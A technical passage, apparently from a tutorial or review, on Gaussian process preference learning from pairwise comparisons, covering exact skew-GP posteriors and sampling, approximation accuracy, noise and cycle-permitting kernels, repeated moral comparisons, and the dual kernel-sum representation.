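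The bound also makes it easy to combine different kinds of data, because each kind only adds terms to it. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) combined comparisons of robot gaits with people's ratings of how confident they were in each choice. The ratings improved the fitted preference model. In a simulated example, the model fitted to comparisons alone tended to be underconfident about pairs that were far apart.

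### The exact posterior and how to sample from it

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) proved in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that the posterior under the probit formula is a skew Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of items follow a skewed version of the Gaussian.

The idea behind the proof extends the noisy difference D from the three-item example to many answers. For answer k, let Dₖ be the winner's utility minus the loser's, plus noise of variance 2σ². Before the person answers, all the Dₖ and all the utilities are jointly Gaussian. The answers reveal only that every Dₖ is positive, so

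p(u | answers) = N(u; 0, K) × Φ(z₁) × … × Φ(z_m) / P(D₁ > 0, …, D_m > 0)

where N(u; 0, K) is the density of the prior. The denominator is the evidence, which has no general formula when there are many answers. The exact form of the posterior is therefore known, while its means and probabilities still require numerical work.

Sampling avoids the denominator. Let A be a matrix with one row per answer, containing 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere. The differences have prior covariance C = AKAᵀ + 2σ²I, and each posterior sample of the utilities has two parts:

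u = KAᵀC⁻¹D + e

The vector e is ordinary Gaussian noise with covariance K − KAᵀC⁻¹AK, which is easy to draw. D is harder to draw because it must come from a Gaussian with covariance C restricted to positive values. Drawing from the unrestricted Gaussian and discarding any draw with a negative entry is impractical with more than a few comparisons. For 20 comparisons between 40 unrelated items, only about one draw in a million would have all 20 entries positive.

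Linear elliptical slice sampling never discards a draw. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate it with one noise-free comparison, where it works on the utilities directly. Applied to D, the steps are:

1. Start from a vector D in which every entry is positive.
2. Draw a second vector ν from the unrestricted Gaussian with covariance C.
3. Form the ellipse D cos θ + ν sin θ, where the angle θ runs through a full circle.
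4. Calculate which angles keep every entry positive. They form a single arc.
5. Pick an angle at random from this arc. The corresponding point is the next sample, and the procedure repeats from there.

For example, suppose there are two answers, with D = (1, 0.5) and ν = (−1, 0.5). The first entry stays positive for angles between −135° and 45°, and the second for angles between −45° and 135°. Both are positive between −45° and 45°, so the sampler picks an angle from that range. An angle of 30° gives (0.37, 0.68). The procedure leaves the distribution unchanged because, if D and ν are independent and each has covariance C, then D cos θ + ν sin θ also has covariance C.

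Each additional answer can shorten the arc. A shorter arc makes the steps smaller and successive samples more alike, so covering the posterior takes more samples. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew 60,000 samples for a noise-free version of the room-temperature example with 19 answers.

In this form, computing time also depends on different quantities than it does for Laplace, because the matrix C has one row per comparison and factorising it takes time proportional to m³. With 2,800 answers about eight gain levels, C is 2,800 × 2,800, while K is still 8 × 8.

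Gibbs sampling is an alternative that redraws one entry of D at a time, given the current values of the others, so each step only requires sampling from a one-dimensional truncated Gaussian. In *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023) argue that Gibbs sampling is efficient in practice.

### How much the choice of method matters

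Takeno and colleagues also used long Gibbs runs as a reference for checking the Gaussian approximations. The Laplace approximation underestimated every quantity they examined. Expectation propagation got the means and credible intervals right but the predicted probabilities for comparisons wrong. The single-answer example has the same pattern, so a likely cause is that a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance still has the wrong shape near zero, where the answer to a comparison changes.

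*Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) reports a similar result for sorting items into two classes, where the probit formula applies to a single function value instead of the difference between two. All the methods used the same kernel and hyperparameters. The Laplace approximation matched the peak of the posterior but put probability in the wrong places, and expectation propagation covered the posterior better.

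These errors can affect which item a program recommends. Benavoli and colleagues found that the exact posterior can be highly skewed, and that the Laplace approximation then fits it poorly. In their simulated searches for the best item, the skew Gaussian process reached good items in fewer comparisons than Laplace did. Both methods used the same hyperparameters, so this is good evidence that the Laplace approximation caused the difference.

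By contrast, Shao and colleagues later found that Laplace did better than both expectation propagation and Gibbs sampling in simulated searches. However, their Laplace version chose its questions with a rule designed for comparisons, while the other two used expected improvement, which is designed for numerical scores. The result therefore favours one complete system over two others, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the posteriors were, because a good rule for choosing questions may compensate for a poor approximation.

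Gaussian approximations remain common partly because many calculations after fitting have simple formulas only if the posterior is Gaussian. Menn and colleagues, for example, search for better items by following the slope and curvature of the estimated utility. They can calculate the uncertainty of both because the derivatives of a Gaussian process are also Gaussian. With samples, a program would have to average over thousands of functions at each step.

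A more accurate inference method cannot recover information that the answers don't contain. According to Shao and colleagues, if every question introduces two new items, the comparisons carry information about no more than about half of the directions in which the utilities can vary, even with the exact posterior. The matrix of second derivatives can then have very unequal curvatures in different directions, which makes the Laplace calculation sensitive to numerical error.

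They add a small penalty to each utility when searching for the peak, with a larger penalty where the prior is less certain. They leave the penalty out of the covariance because including it would make the model's uncertainty too low. Applying the penalty only when the model had little uncertainty about recent comparisons improved the final result by 10% to 24% on five of 11 simulated problems and made no significant difference on the other six. Adding the same constant for every item, a common numerical fix, made results significantly worse on five problems and better on none.

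### Inducing points

The Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and variational inference all become slow when there are many distinct items, because they work with the n × n matrix K. Inducing points reduce the computation. The modeller chooses r locations in the feature space, with r much smaller than n, and the method learns a Gaussian distribution for the utilities at those locations only. The Gaussian process prior then interpolates the utility of every other item, so the answers affect those utilities only through the r learned values.

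The time needed is roughly proportional to nr² instead of n³, so for a fixed r it grows linearly with n. With 10,000 items and 100 inducing points, this is about 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹². Wu and colleagues describe a variational version in which q is a Gaussian over the r values, and the optimiser finds it by maximising the evidence lower bound. The first term of the bound is a sum over answers, so each optimisation step can use a small random batch of them.

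The approximation loses detail between the inducing points. For example, with one frequency band and a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 6 decibels, knowing the utilities at two inducing points 6 decibels apart leaves only 3% of the prior variance unexplained at the setting halfway between them. This rises to 35% if the points are 12 decibels apart and 79% if they are 18 decibels apart. The variational method keeps the unexplained variance as uncertainty, so its predictions between widely spaced points are vague, and it can miss a narrow peak in the listener's preferences.

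More features make it harder to cover the space. At 6-decibel spacing, five points cover a 24-decibel range in one band. Five bands with separate utility functions need 25 points, but a joint model of all five bands would need a grid of 5⁵ = 3,125 points. Optimising the points' locations helps if the items cluster in a small part of the space.

*Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2012) adapted the idea to the pairwise probit model, with a view to perceptual experiments. Tests on one toy example and two real data sets showed both gains and pitfalls. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a variational approximation to fit one of their preference models to a large set of film ratings. When one person answers a few hundred questions, the full matrix is usually small enough to use without inducing points.

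### Software

Free Python libraries for fitting these models differ in their default approximation. BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation, has a ready-made model called PairwiseGP, which uses the Laplace approximation. Shao and colleagues used PairwiseGP in their simulated searches. GPyTorch, the Gaussian process library that BoTorch is built on, provides general tools for variational inference with inducing points, which the modeller can combine with a likelihood for comparisons.

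Benavoli and Azzimonti wrote prefGP to accompany their tutorial. For consistent preferences, it chooses the hyperparameters by replacing the sharp cuts with smooth curves and using a Laplace approximation to the evidence. It then draws the utilities by linear elliptical slice sampling. These samples follow the exact posterior for the chosen hyperparameters, but a poorly chosen length-scale would still distort the predictions.

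## Indifference, errors and inconsistent preferences

The probit formula is one assumption about how a person turns utilities into answers. Other assumptions suit a person who never makes mistakes, who sometimes can't tell two items apart, or who has several conflicting goals. In each case the modeller changes the likelihood and keeps the same kind of Gaussian process prior on utility. Suppose that the utility of item a exceeds that of item b by 0.3 or by 1. Three common assumptions then predict these answers:

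| Assumption | Difference of 0.3 | Difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent | a, always | a, always |
| Just noticeable difference of 0.4 | "cannot tell", always | a, always |
| Probit errors, √2 σ = 1 | a 62%, b 38% | a 84%, b 16% |

### Fully consistent answers

If a person always picks the item with the higher utility, the likelihood is 1 for utility functions that agree with all the answers and 0 for all others, so the posterior is the truncated Gaussian described earlier.

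Benavoli and Azzimonti tried this likelihood on the woman with three favourite home temperatures. They simulated her answers to 19 questions about whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, none of which involved 17 or 18, and set the length-scale to 1.5 degrees. She preferred 19 and 20 degrees in every comparison that included either, but never compared them with each other. Since 18 is close to 19 (the prior covariance of their utilities is 0.80), her preference for 19 also raises the expected utility of 18. The posterior for u(20) − u(18) covered both positive and negative values, so it was unclear which of the two she preferred. With 40 answers, the posterior clearly favoured 20, as it did under the probit model, although she had still not compared 20 and 18 directly.

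If the person says a ≻ b and later b ≻ a, this likelihood is zero for every utility function, so the posterior does not exist.

### "Cannot tell" answers

In 1956, R. Duncan Luce proposed that people notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. A person says a ≻ b if u(a) > u(b) + δ. If the two utilities are within δ of each other, the person says they "cannot tell" which option they prefer.

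Luce's rule accounts for the listener who can hear a 6-decibel change but neither of the 3-decibel steps in it. If her utility rises by 0.1 per decibel and δ is 0.4, each step changes her utility by 0.3, which is less than δ, while the whole change is 0.6, which is more. Her answers violate negative transitivity even though she has an ordinary utility function and makes no mistakes. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because if a beats b by more than δ and b beats c by more than δ, then a beats c by more than 2δ.

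A "cannot tell" answer is informative because it limits how large a difference can be. In a second simulation, Benavoli and Azzimonti let the woman say that she could not tell 15 from 19 degrees or 19 from 21. With these two answers and 17 strict preferences, the model already gave a high probability that 20 was better than 18. Whether she could tell 13 from 18 was still unclear, but after 40 answers the model gave a high probability that she could not.

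If the program forces a person to choose between options she values about equally, it can't record her indifference, and her answers may be nearly random. Her preferences may then look contradictory.

### Errors that are likelier between close utilities

The probit likelihood allows for such forced choices. Contradictory answers lower the likelihood but never make it zero, so the posterior always exists. As the noise σ shrinks to zero, the probit likelihood approaches the likelihood for fully consistent answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti use this limit to justify the common practice of applying the probit formula even to people known to be consistent.

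In the temperature example, the probit model still performed well when the researchers raised σ from 0.05 to 0.2, which produced many more errors.

The usual probit likelihood assumes new noise in every comparison. This is reasonable for lapses of attention, but other disturbances last longer. If a draught makes 19 degrees unpleasant on the day of the survey, it affects every answer about 19 degrees. The difference is easy to see with three items of equal utility:

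| Event | New noise in each comparison | One noise value per item |
|---|---|---|
| a beats both b and c | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The three answers form a cycle | 1/4 | 0 |

If the noise is drawn again for each comparison, the answers to the three pairwise comparisons among three items are independent coin flips, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. If each item keeps one noise value across comparisons, the person ranks the items by their noisy utilities, so the answers are always consistent with each other, although they may be wrong.

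Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated such a draught by disturbing each temperature's utility once and then generating 80 comparisons from the disturbed utilities. The usual probit model treated the disturbances as real preferences, so it estimated the wrong utility curve with too little uncertainty. A model with one noise value per item avoided this. Consistent answers within one session are therefore weak evidence that a person would answer the same way next week.

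### Several conflicting utilities

A person may also hesitate because two items are good in different ways. For example, a hearing-aid setting can make speech clearer but loud noises less comfortable. If the listener adds up clarity and comfort, the sum is a utility function and the single-utility model still applies. Otherwise, the model needs a separate utility function for each goal, each with a Gaussian process prior.

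One possible rule is that she prefers a to b only if a is better on every goal. Otherwise she reports a conflict. Benavoli and Azzimonti allow for errors by multiplying one probit factor for each goal. Suppose that a is better than b by 1 in clarity and worse by 0.5 in comfort, with σ = 1 in their version of the formula, which divides the difference by σ. The probabilities are:

- a ≻ b: Φ(1) × Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.26
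- b ≻ a: Φ(−1) × Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.11
- conflict: 1 − 0.26 − 0.11 = 0.63

A listener may say "I can't decide" because two settings sound the same or because each is better on a different goal. Under Luce's model, the answer means that the utilities are close. Under a model with a separate utility for each goal, they can be far apart, but in opposite directions on the two goals. A program could ask the listener which she means, since the answer would affect its next suggestion. If the settings sound the same, either will do, but if the goals conflict, a third setting might be better on both.

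The rule also matters when people pick several items from a list. Suppose three settings have clarity and comfort utilities of (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). A person who rejects only settings that are worse than another on both goals would keep all three. A person who keeps only settings that are best on at least one goal would reject (2, 2). Benavoli and Azzimonti give a likelihood for each rule.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

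All these likelihoods depend only on differences in utility, so the zero point is arbitrary. The model can find a listener's favourite hearing-aid setting, but it can't determine whether she likes that setting or merely dislikes the others more. Including "no hearing aid" among the items would show whether she prefers the setting to wearing no hearing aid, though the utility of "no hearing aid" would still be arbitrary.

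The likelihood determines what can be learned about the scale of utility from the answers. If the answers are fully consistent, utility is only ordinal, so Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the prior variance at 1. If the model includes a just noticeable difference, utility is measured in units of δ. They call the scale weakly identifiable in this case, meaning that the answers contain limited information about it.

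With probit errors, utility is measured in units of the noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rescale utility so that √2 σ = 1. The answers can then determine the ratio of the prior standard deviation s to the noise standard deviation σ. Repeated questions are especially useful for this. For two items with unrelated utilities, the correlation in Sheppard's formula is r = s²/(s² + σ²), so the probability of getting the same answer twice is 67% if s = σ and 86% if s = 3σ.

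Utilities are measured in units of the noise in each listener's answers, so a listener whose utilities range twice as widely as another's may have stronger preferences, or may just answer more consistently because of better hearing or more patience with the test.

### Graded answers

With plain comparisons, the model can estimate the size of a difference in utility only indirectly, from errors and from other comparisons. A graded answer gives more direct evidence. After choosing an item, the person rates the strength of her preference or her confidence, usually on a numbered (Likert) scale.

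Wu and colleagues proposed a likelihood for such ratings. It divides the possible values of |u(a) − u(b)| into intervals, one for each rating. The probability of a rating is proportional to e^(−distance), where the distance is how far |u(a) − u(b)| lies from that rating's interval. Suppose the intervals for "slight", "moderate" and "strong" are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and above 1. If the utilities differ by 0.7, the distances are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and the probabilities are 32%, 39% and 29%. If they differ by 3, "strong" has a probability of 82%. The method learns the boundaries between the intervals from the data, because people use rating scales differently.

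They tested this on five people who had each touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which surface in each pair was rougher and rated their confidence from one to nine. The researchers trained the model on 20 of each person's answers, tested it on the other 30 and repeated this with 100 random splits. Adding the ratings improved predictions for four of the five people. The fifth gave the top rating 48% of the time and seven or more 84% of the time, which left little variation to learn from. Ratings also helped in their robot-gait test, but all 472 answers in that test came from one of the researchers.

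Roughness is a matter of perception, so the surface experiment is only indirect evidence about preferences. The question should also make clear whether it is about confidence or strength of preference, since the two can differ. Ratings also take time and effort, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may be best to collect them only early on, when the model is most uncertain. Even with ratings, the zero point of utility remains arbitrary, because a rating depends only on a difference in utility.

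### The preference kernel

All these models start from a utility for each item. A model can instead work directly with pairs. Let q(a, b) be the strength of the preference for a over b, so that a positive value favours a. If the person has a utility function, then q(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). A difference of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so a Gaussian process prior on u implies one on q. Its kernel is the covariance of two such differences:

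Cov(q(a, b), q(c, d)) = Cov(u(a) − u(b), u(c) − u(d))

Multiplying out gives one term for each combination of an item from the first pair and an item from the second:

k_pref((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c)

This is the preference kernel, and the covariances 0.787 and 0.865 in the earlier three-item example are two of its values. Houlsby and colleagues used it to turn preference learning into classification. Each pair of items becomes a single input, the answer is its class, and standard software for Gaussian process classification can then fit the model and make predictions. The model is the same as Chu and Ghahramani's, so it makes the same predictions.

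The kernel ensures that swapping a and b changes the sign of the preference strength q, so the probabilities of a ≻ b and b ≻ a always sum to 1. It also ensures that strengths add along a chain, q(a, b) + q(b, c) = q(a, c), so if q(a, b) and q(b, c) are positive, q(a, c) must be positive too.

An ordinary classifier has neither property built in. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person whose comfort depends on temperature and humidity, trained three models on 130 comparisons and tested them on 60 others, repeating this 50 times. The model with the preference kernel predicted 95% of the answers correctly, compared with 86% for a standard Gaussian process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. On comparisons whose answers followed by transitivity from two training answers, the model with the preference kernel was correct every time and the other two were correct 94% of the time. The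 simulated person had a utility function, so these results show the value of assuming transitivity when it is true.

### A kernel that permits cycles

Suppose another person prefers 15 degrees to 20, 20 to 25, and 25 to 15. No utility function fits these answers, because u(15) would have to be greater than itself. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, argue that such cycles can be real features of a person's preferences. For example, something about one item may change the criterion the person uses, but only when she compares that item with certain other items.

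A cycle can also arise if someone picks whichever item is better on most of three goals. If the items score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the first beats the second on two goals, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with goals in place of voters.

Their model uses a kernel from earlier work by Pahikkala and colleagues. Start with an arbitrary random function f(a, b) of two items, with covariance k(a, c) k(b, d), and set q(a, b) = (f(a, b) − f(b, a))/√2. Swapping the items then changes the sign of q, as it should, but the strengths no longer have to add up along a chain. The covariance of q works out as

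k((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) k(b, d) − k(a, d) k(b, c)

Chau and colleagues proved that, with a suitable base kernel k, functions built from this kernel can approximate any continuous pattern of preference strengths that changes sign when the two items are swapped and approaches zero at infinity.

The temperature cycle, with answers 15 ≻ 20, 20 ≻ 25 and 25 ≻ 15, shows how the two kernels differ. Let the prior variance of utility be 1 and √2 σ = 1. With a length-scale of 1.5 degrees, temperatures 5 degrees apart have a covariance of 0.004, which we can treat as zero.

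| Quantity | Preference kernel | Kernel that permits cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of q(15, 20) and q(20, 25) | −1 | 0 |
| Probability of 25 ≻ 15 after the first two answers | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Prior probability of all three answers | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Probability of the same cycle ten times in a row | below 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,331 |

With the preference kernel, the first two answers suggest that 15 is better than 25, so the third is surprising but possible. A single cycle is only about three times as probable under the kernel that permits cycles, which is weak evidence. Ten identical cycles are much stronger evidence. The three utility differences must add up to zero, and the product of their probit factors is then largest when all three are zero. No utility function can therefore give the cycle a probability above (1/2)³ = 1/8, or (1/8)¹⁰ for ten in a row. The best-fitting utility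 function treats the three temperatures as equally good and predicts every answer with a probability of one half. After ten cycles, the kernel that permits them would predict each of the three answers with a probability of 11/12.

The more flexible kernel needs more answers to find an item that is good in general. After the single answer 15 ≻ 20, the preference kernel gives a probability of 0.61 that the person also prefers 15 to 10, because 15 has won a comparison. The more flexible kernel gives 0.50, because under it a win against one item is no evidence about how the winner compares with an unrelated item.

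Chau and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. They generated comparisons among 30 items that belonged to one, two or five hidden groups, with a different utility function for each combination of groups. With more groups, the standard utility model became much less accurate, while the model that permits cycles stayed accurate. With one group, and so one utility function, the standard model was better when there were few comparisons. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) repeats this simulation and adds a version in which one item beats another only if it is better on all the hidden utilities. The same utilities can therefore produce cycles or undecided answers, depending on how the person combines them.

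Chau and colleagues also ran tests on four real data sets, training on 70% of the comparisons and predicting the rest. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over 20 random splits.

| Data set | Items | GP that permits cycles | GP on utility | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 78 | 51 | 71 |
| Flat-lizard contests | 77 | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| American football, 19 seasons | 32 | 59 | 51 | 65 |
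| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 74 | 66 | 62 |

The model that permits cycles was more accurate than the standard one on all four data sets, and the difference was significant on all but the lizard data. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are common in real data. However, none of these data sets contains preferences that people stated, and the results are weak evidence of cycles even for animals and football teams.

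The logistic regression was trained on every pair in both orders, which gives the two items opposite weights. Its score is therefore a difference between two linear utilities and can't represent a cycle. It was still the most accurate method for football, and it reached 71% for the chameleons, where the Gaussian process on utility was close to guessing. At least part of the Gaussian process's error therefore came from a poor fit, which a better utility function could have corrected. In the citation data, papers mostly cite older papers, so publication dates alone would rank nearly all of them without a cycle.

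### Repeated moral comparisons

Asking the same person the same question several times gives better evidence about people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependants, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

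On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent on the two cases where seven features favoured one patient and only one feature favoured the other. The study excluded people who failed attention checks, so the rate among all participants may have been higher. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of kidney allocation with ten sessions, reports in its abstract that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers on controversial cases. Its detailed results imply somewhat lower rates. The changes were again concentrated in cases where the two patients had similar scores.

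Noise around a fixed utility function would explain much of this. Keswani and colleagues estimated a linear utility for each person and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' utilities were closer. They argue that this instability is more than random noise because it is related to difficulty, the number of features a person uses and the time taken. But the probit and logistic formulas also predict less stable answers when utilities are closer, so the link with difficulty can't be used to distinguish noise from a change of mind.

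Some results also suggest that people's preferences really changed. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but errors around a fixed utility would not depend on elapsed time. Among the 153 people with both unstable answers and unstable models, predictions also got worse as more questions passed since training. This trend was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Growing fatigue could have contributed by making later answers noisier.

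Those 153 people also appeared to change the weights they gave to different features. This finding is less convincing, because the study's measure adds up the changes from session to session and so can only increase. With 60 noisy answers per session, the estimated weights would vary even if the person's values stayed the same.

People may also learn as they answer. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired and took a shortcut. In the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. For such people, the questions may help form the preference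 that the model is meant to measure.

Some people may have no settled utility function. Two interviewees had strategies that were unclear or seemed to vary between comparisons. Four others wanted more information about the patients. If they made different assumptions about the patients on different days, their answers would change even if their values stayed the same.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't separate these explanations for an individual, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. If the changes are noise, a model should average over all the answers. It should give more weight to the later answers if the person has thought further, and to the earlier ones if she is tired.

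### Whether to treat cycles as noise

The kidney studies repeated the same pairs, which shows how stable an answer is but does not test for cycles. Testing for cycles would require asking about all three pairs among three items, preferably several times.

One reason to treat cycles as noise is that noise easily produces them. When someone chooses at random between equally good items, three items give a cycle a quarter of the time. If the person does have a utility function, a model that assumes one makes better use of a few answers, as in the simulation with temperature and humidity. A utility function also gives a program something to maximise, whereas in a cycle every item loses to another, so none is best. Benavoli and Azzimonti add that modelling the causes of apparent irrationality, such as noise, thresholds and multiple goals, is more insightful and more accurate than assuming that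 the person is simply irrational.

A drawback of utility models is that they can't learn a real cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As she repeats these three answers, the model assigns increasing probability to the items being equally good, although she has a firm preference within each pair. A program using the model might then pick any of the three and tell her that the choice makes no difference.

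Repeating the three questions can help distinguish a real cycle from one caused by noise between equally good items. A cycle caused by noise is as likely to run in one direction as in the other, while a real cycle keeps the same direction. If the direction stays the same, the modeller can look for a missing feature before abandoning the utility function. For example, the person may have preferred 15 degrees to 20 after exercise, 20 to 25 at her desk and 25 to 15 on the sofa. Once the model includes her activity as a feature, an ordinary utility function fits all three answers.

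## The dual representation: utility as a weighted sum of kernels

Every model so far has learned a person's utility function from that person's answers alone. A hearing clinic usually also has earlier patients' answers to similar questions. If people's preferences are alike, those answers could give the next patient's model a better starting point than a Gaussian process with mean zero. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes made such sharing easier in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* (2009) by describing each person's utility function with a finite list of weights.

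### Sharing parameters or sharing functions

Sharing information between people is simple if the model is parametric. With a linear utility on five frequency bands, each person has five weights. A Gaussian distribution with five means and a 5 × 5 covariance matrix can describe how these weights vary between people and serve as the prior for a new patient. But the fixed form limits which preferences the model can represent.

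A Gaussian process is more flexible, but people's models then have to share a distribution over functions, which covers infinitely many items. Yu, Tresp and Schwaighofer (2005), who worked on the same problem with numerical data in *Learning Gaussian Processes from Multiple Tasks*, say that such a distribution is very difficult to handle directly unless a finite set of parameters determines it. One option is to share only the kernel's hyperparameters, such as the length-scale. The new patient's model would then reflect how smooth utility functions tend to be, but not that most listeners dislike a high gain in some band.

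Birlutiu and colleagues write each person's utility as a weighted sum of kernels:

u(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where α has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_α and covariance Σ_α

In this dual representation, the sum runs over the n data items, which are the same for everyone. With a squared-exponential kernel, each term is a bump centred on one data item, and αᵢ is the bump's height. Each person has their own α, so the shared prior is an ordinary Gaussian distribution over n numbers. A program can estimate this distribution from many people's answers.

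### The representer theorem

The formula was inspired by the representer theorem, which concerns the problem of finding the best function for some data. "Best" means the lowest total of two terms, one for how badly the function fits the data and one that penalises its norm. The norm is a measure of size that the kernel defines, and it is larger for functions with sharper changes. An early version of the theorem covered squared errors. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to any measure of fit that depends only on the function's values at the data items. The best function is then always a weighted sum of kernels centred on those items. The proof has three steps:

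1. Split any candidate function into a weighted sum of these kernels and a remainder v that is orthogonal to all of them.
2. The value of a function at xᵢ equals its inner product with the kernel centred on xᵢ, so v is zero at every data item. Removing v therefore leaves the fit unchanged.
3. The squared norm of the candidate is αᵀKα plus the squared norm of v, so removing v reduces the penalty unless v was already zero.

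The function S(u) in Chu and Ghahramani's model has this form, with the log-likelihood of the answers as the measure of fit. This explains why the most probable utilities are û = Kβ, and why the estimate for any other item is also a weighted sum of kernel values.

However, the theorem applies only to the single best function. The answers contain no information about v, because v is zero at every item in the data, so the utility of other items stays uncertain in a Gaussian process. A model that consists only of kernel sums fixes v at zero and therefore understates the uncertainty at new items.

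The dual is semi-parametric in the sense introduced earlier, because the data items determine the number and positions of the bumps. Schölkopf and colleagues instead use "semi-parametric" to mean a kernel sum plus a few fixed functions, such as a constant.

### Equivalence on the data items

With the right prior on the weights, the dual and the Gaussian process are the same model as long as all the questions are about data items. To prove this, let u be the list of utilities of the n data items. The formula for u(x) gives u = Kα. A linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so u has mean Kμ_α and covariance KΣ_αK. Under the Gaussian process, u has some prior mean μ and covariance K. The two distributions are equal if

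Kμ_α = μ and KΣ_αK = K

If K is invertible, the only solution is μ_α = K⁻¹μ and Σ_α = K⁻¹. The likelihood depends only on the utilities of the compared items, so the two models also have the same posterior after any set of answers.

For two data items at 0 and 1, with the kernel k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2) used earlier, the utilities have variance 1 and covariance 0.607. The weights have covariance matrix K⁻¹, so their variance is 1.58 and their covariance is −0.96. They are negatively correlated because the bumps overlap. Each weight moves both utilities in the same direction, so without the negative correlation the two utilities would be too similar. Independent weights with variance 1, for example, would give a correlation of 0.89 instead of 0.61.

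K has no inverse if the utility of some data item is a linear combination of the others' utilities, for instance when two items have identical features. Birlutiu and colleagues then use the pseudo-inverse K⁺, which inverts K in the directions where it has positive variance and is zero in the rest. It satisfies KK⁺K = K, so Σ_α = K⁺ always gives the utilities the right covariance, K. For two identical items with variance 1, every entry of K is 1 and every entry of K⁺ is ¼. The two weights are always equal, each with variance ¼, and their sum, which is the utility of each item, has variance 1.

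The condition on the mean can fail. Suppose three items have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the kernel is linear, k(x, x') = xx'. Then Kμ_α is a multiple of (1, 2, 3) for every μ_α. For a population that tends to like the middle item, a Gaussian process could have a prior mean of (0, 1, 0), but no dual model matches it. A prior mean of zero always satisfies the condition.

Nearly identical items cause numerical trouble even though K is invertible. If two utilities have variance 1 and covariance 0.9999, each weight has a prior variance of about 5,000, and each utility is a small difference between large numbers.

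### What goes wrong at new items

Birlutiu and colleagues note that the equivalence doesn't extend to a new item. The size of the discrepancy follows from the formulas. Let k_x be the list of kernel values between a new item x and the data items. The dual utility of x is k_xᵀα, so with Σ_α = K⁻¹ its prior variance is

k_xᵀK⁻¹k_x

Under the Gaussian process, the prior variance is k(x, x), which is 1 everywhere for this kernel. With data items at 0 and 1, an item at 2 has kernel values 0.135 and 0.607, and the dual variance is

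1.58 × (0.135² + 0.607²) − 2 × 0.96 × 0.135 × 0.607 ≈ 0.45

The same calculation works at other positions:

| Position of the item | Variance under the Gaussian process | Variance under the dual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000002 |

The dual's uncertainty about utility is therefore lowest where there is the least information. All its kernels have decayed to almost nothing by position 5, so the utility there is almost exactly zero whatever the weights are.

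The missing variance has a simple meaning. Under the Gaussian process, the utility of a new item is the sum of two independent parts:

u(x) = k_xᵀK⁻¹u + r(x)

The first part is the best prediction from the data items' utilities, and the dual reproduces it exactly. The dual omits the remainder r(x), whose variance, k(x, x) − k_xᵀK⁻¹k_x, is the uncertainty that would be left if the utilities of all the data items were known. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) shows that this variance is the squared distance between the kernel centred on x and the nearest weighted sum of the data items' kernels. The square root of the variance is also a worst-case error. At position 2 it is √0.55 ≈ 0.74, so if a function has norm 1, an estimate of its value at 2 from its exact values at 0 and 1 can be wrong by up to 0.74.

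Adding data items shrinks the gap near them but never removes it everywhere. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that, for a kernel such as the squared-exponential, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has zero probability of having a finite norm. Every finite kernel sum has a finite norm, so the dual's functions are all smoother than typical draws.

Omitting r(x) doesn't affect the expected utilities, because r(x) has mean zero and the answers don't change it, but it does make predicted choices overconfident. In the three-item example, after the single answer 1 ≻ 0, the probability that the person would prefer item 2 to item 0 is 0.628 under the Gaussian process and 0.644 under the dual. The gap can be larger when more is known about the data items. If u(0) were known to be exactly −2, the probability that the person would prefer an item at 5 to item 0 would be 0.92 under the Gaussian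 process and 0.98 under the dual.

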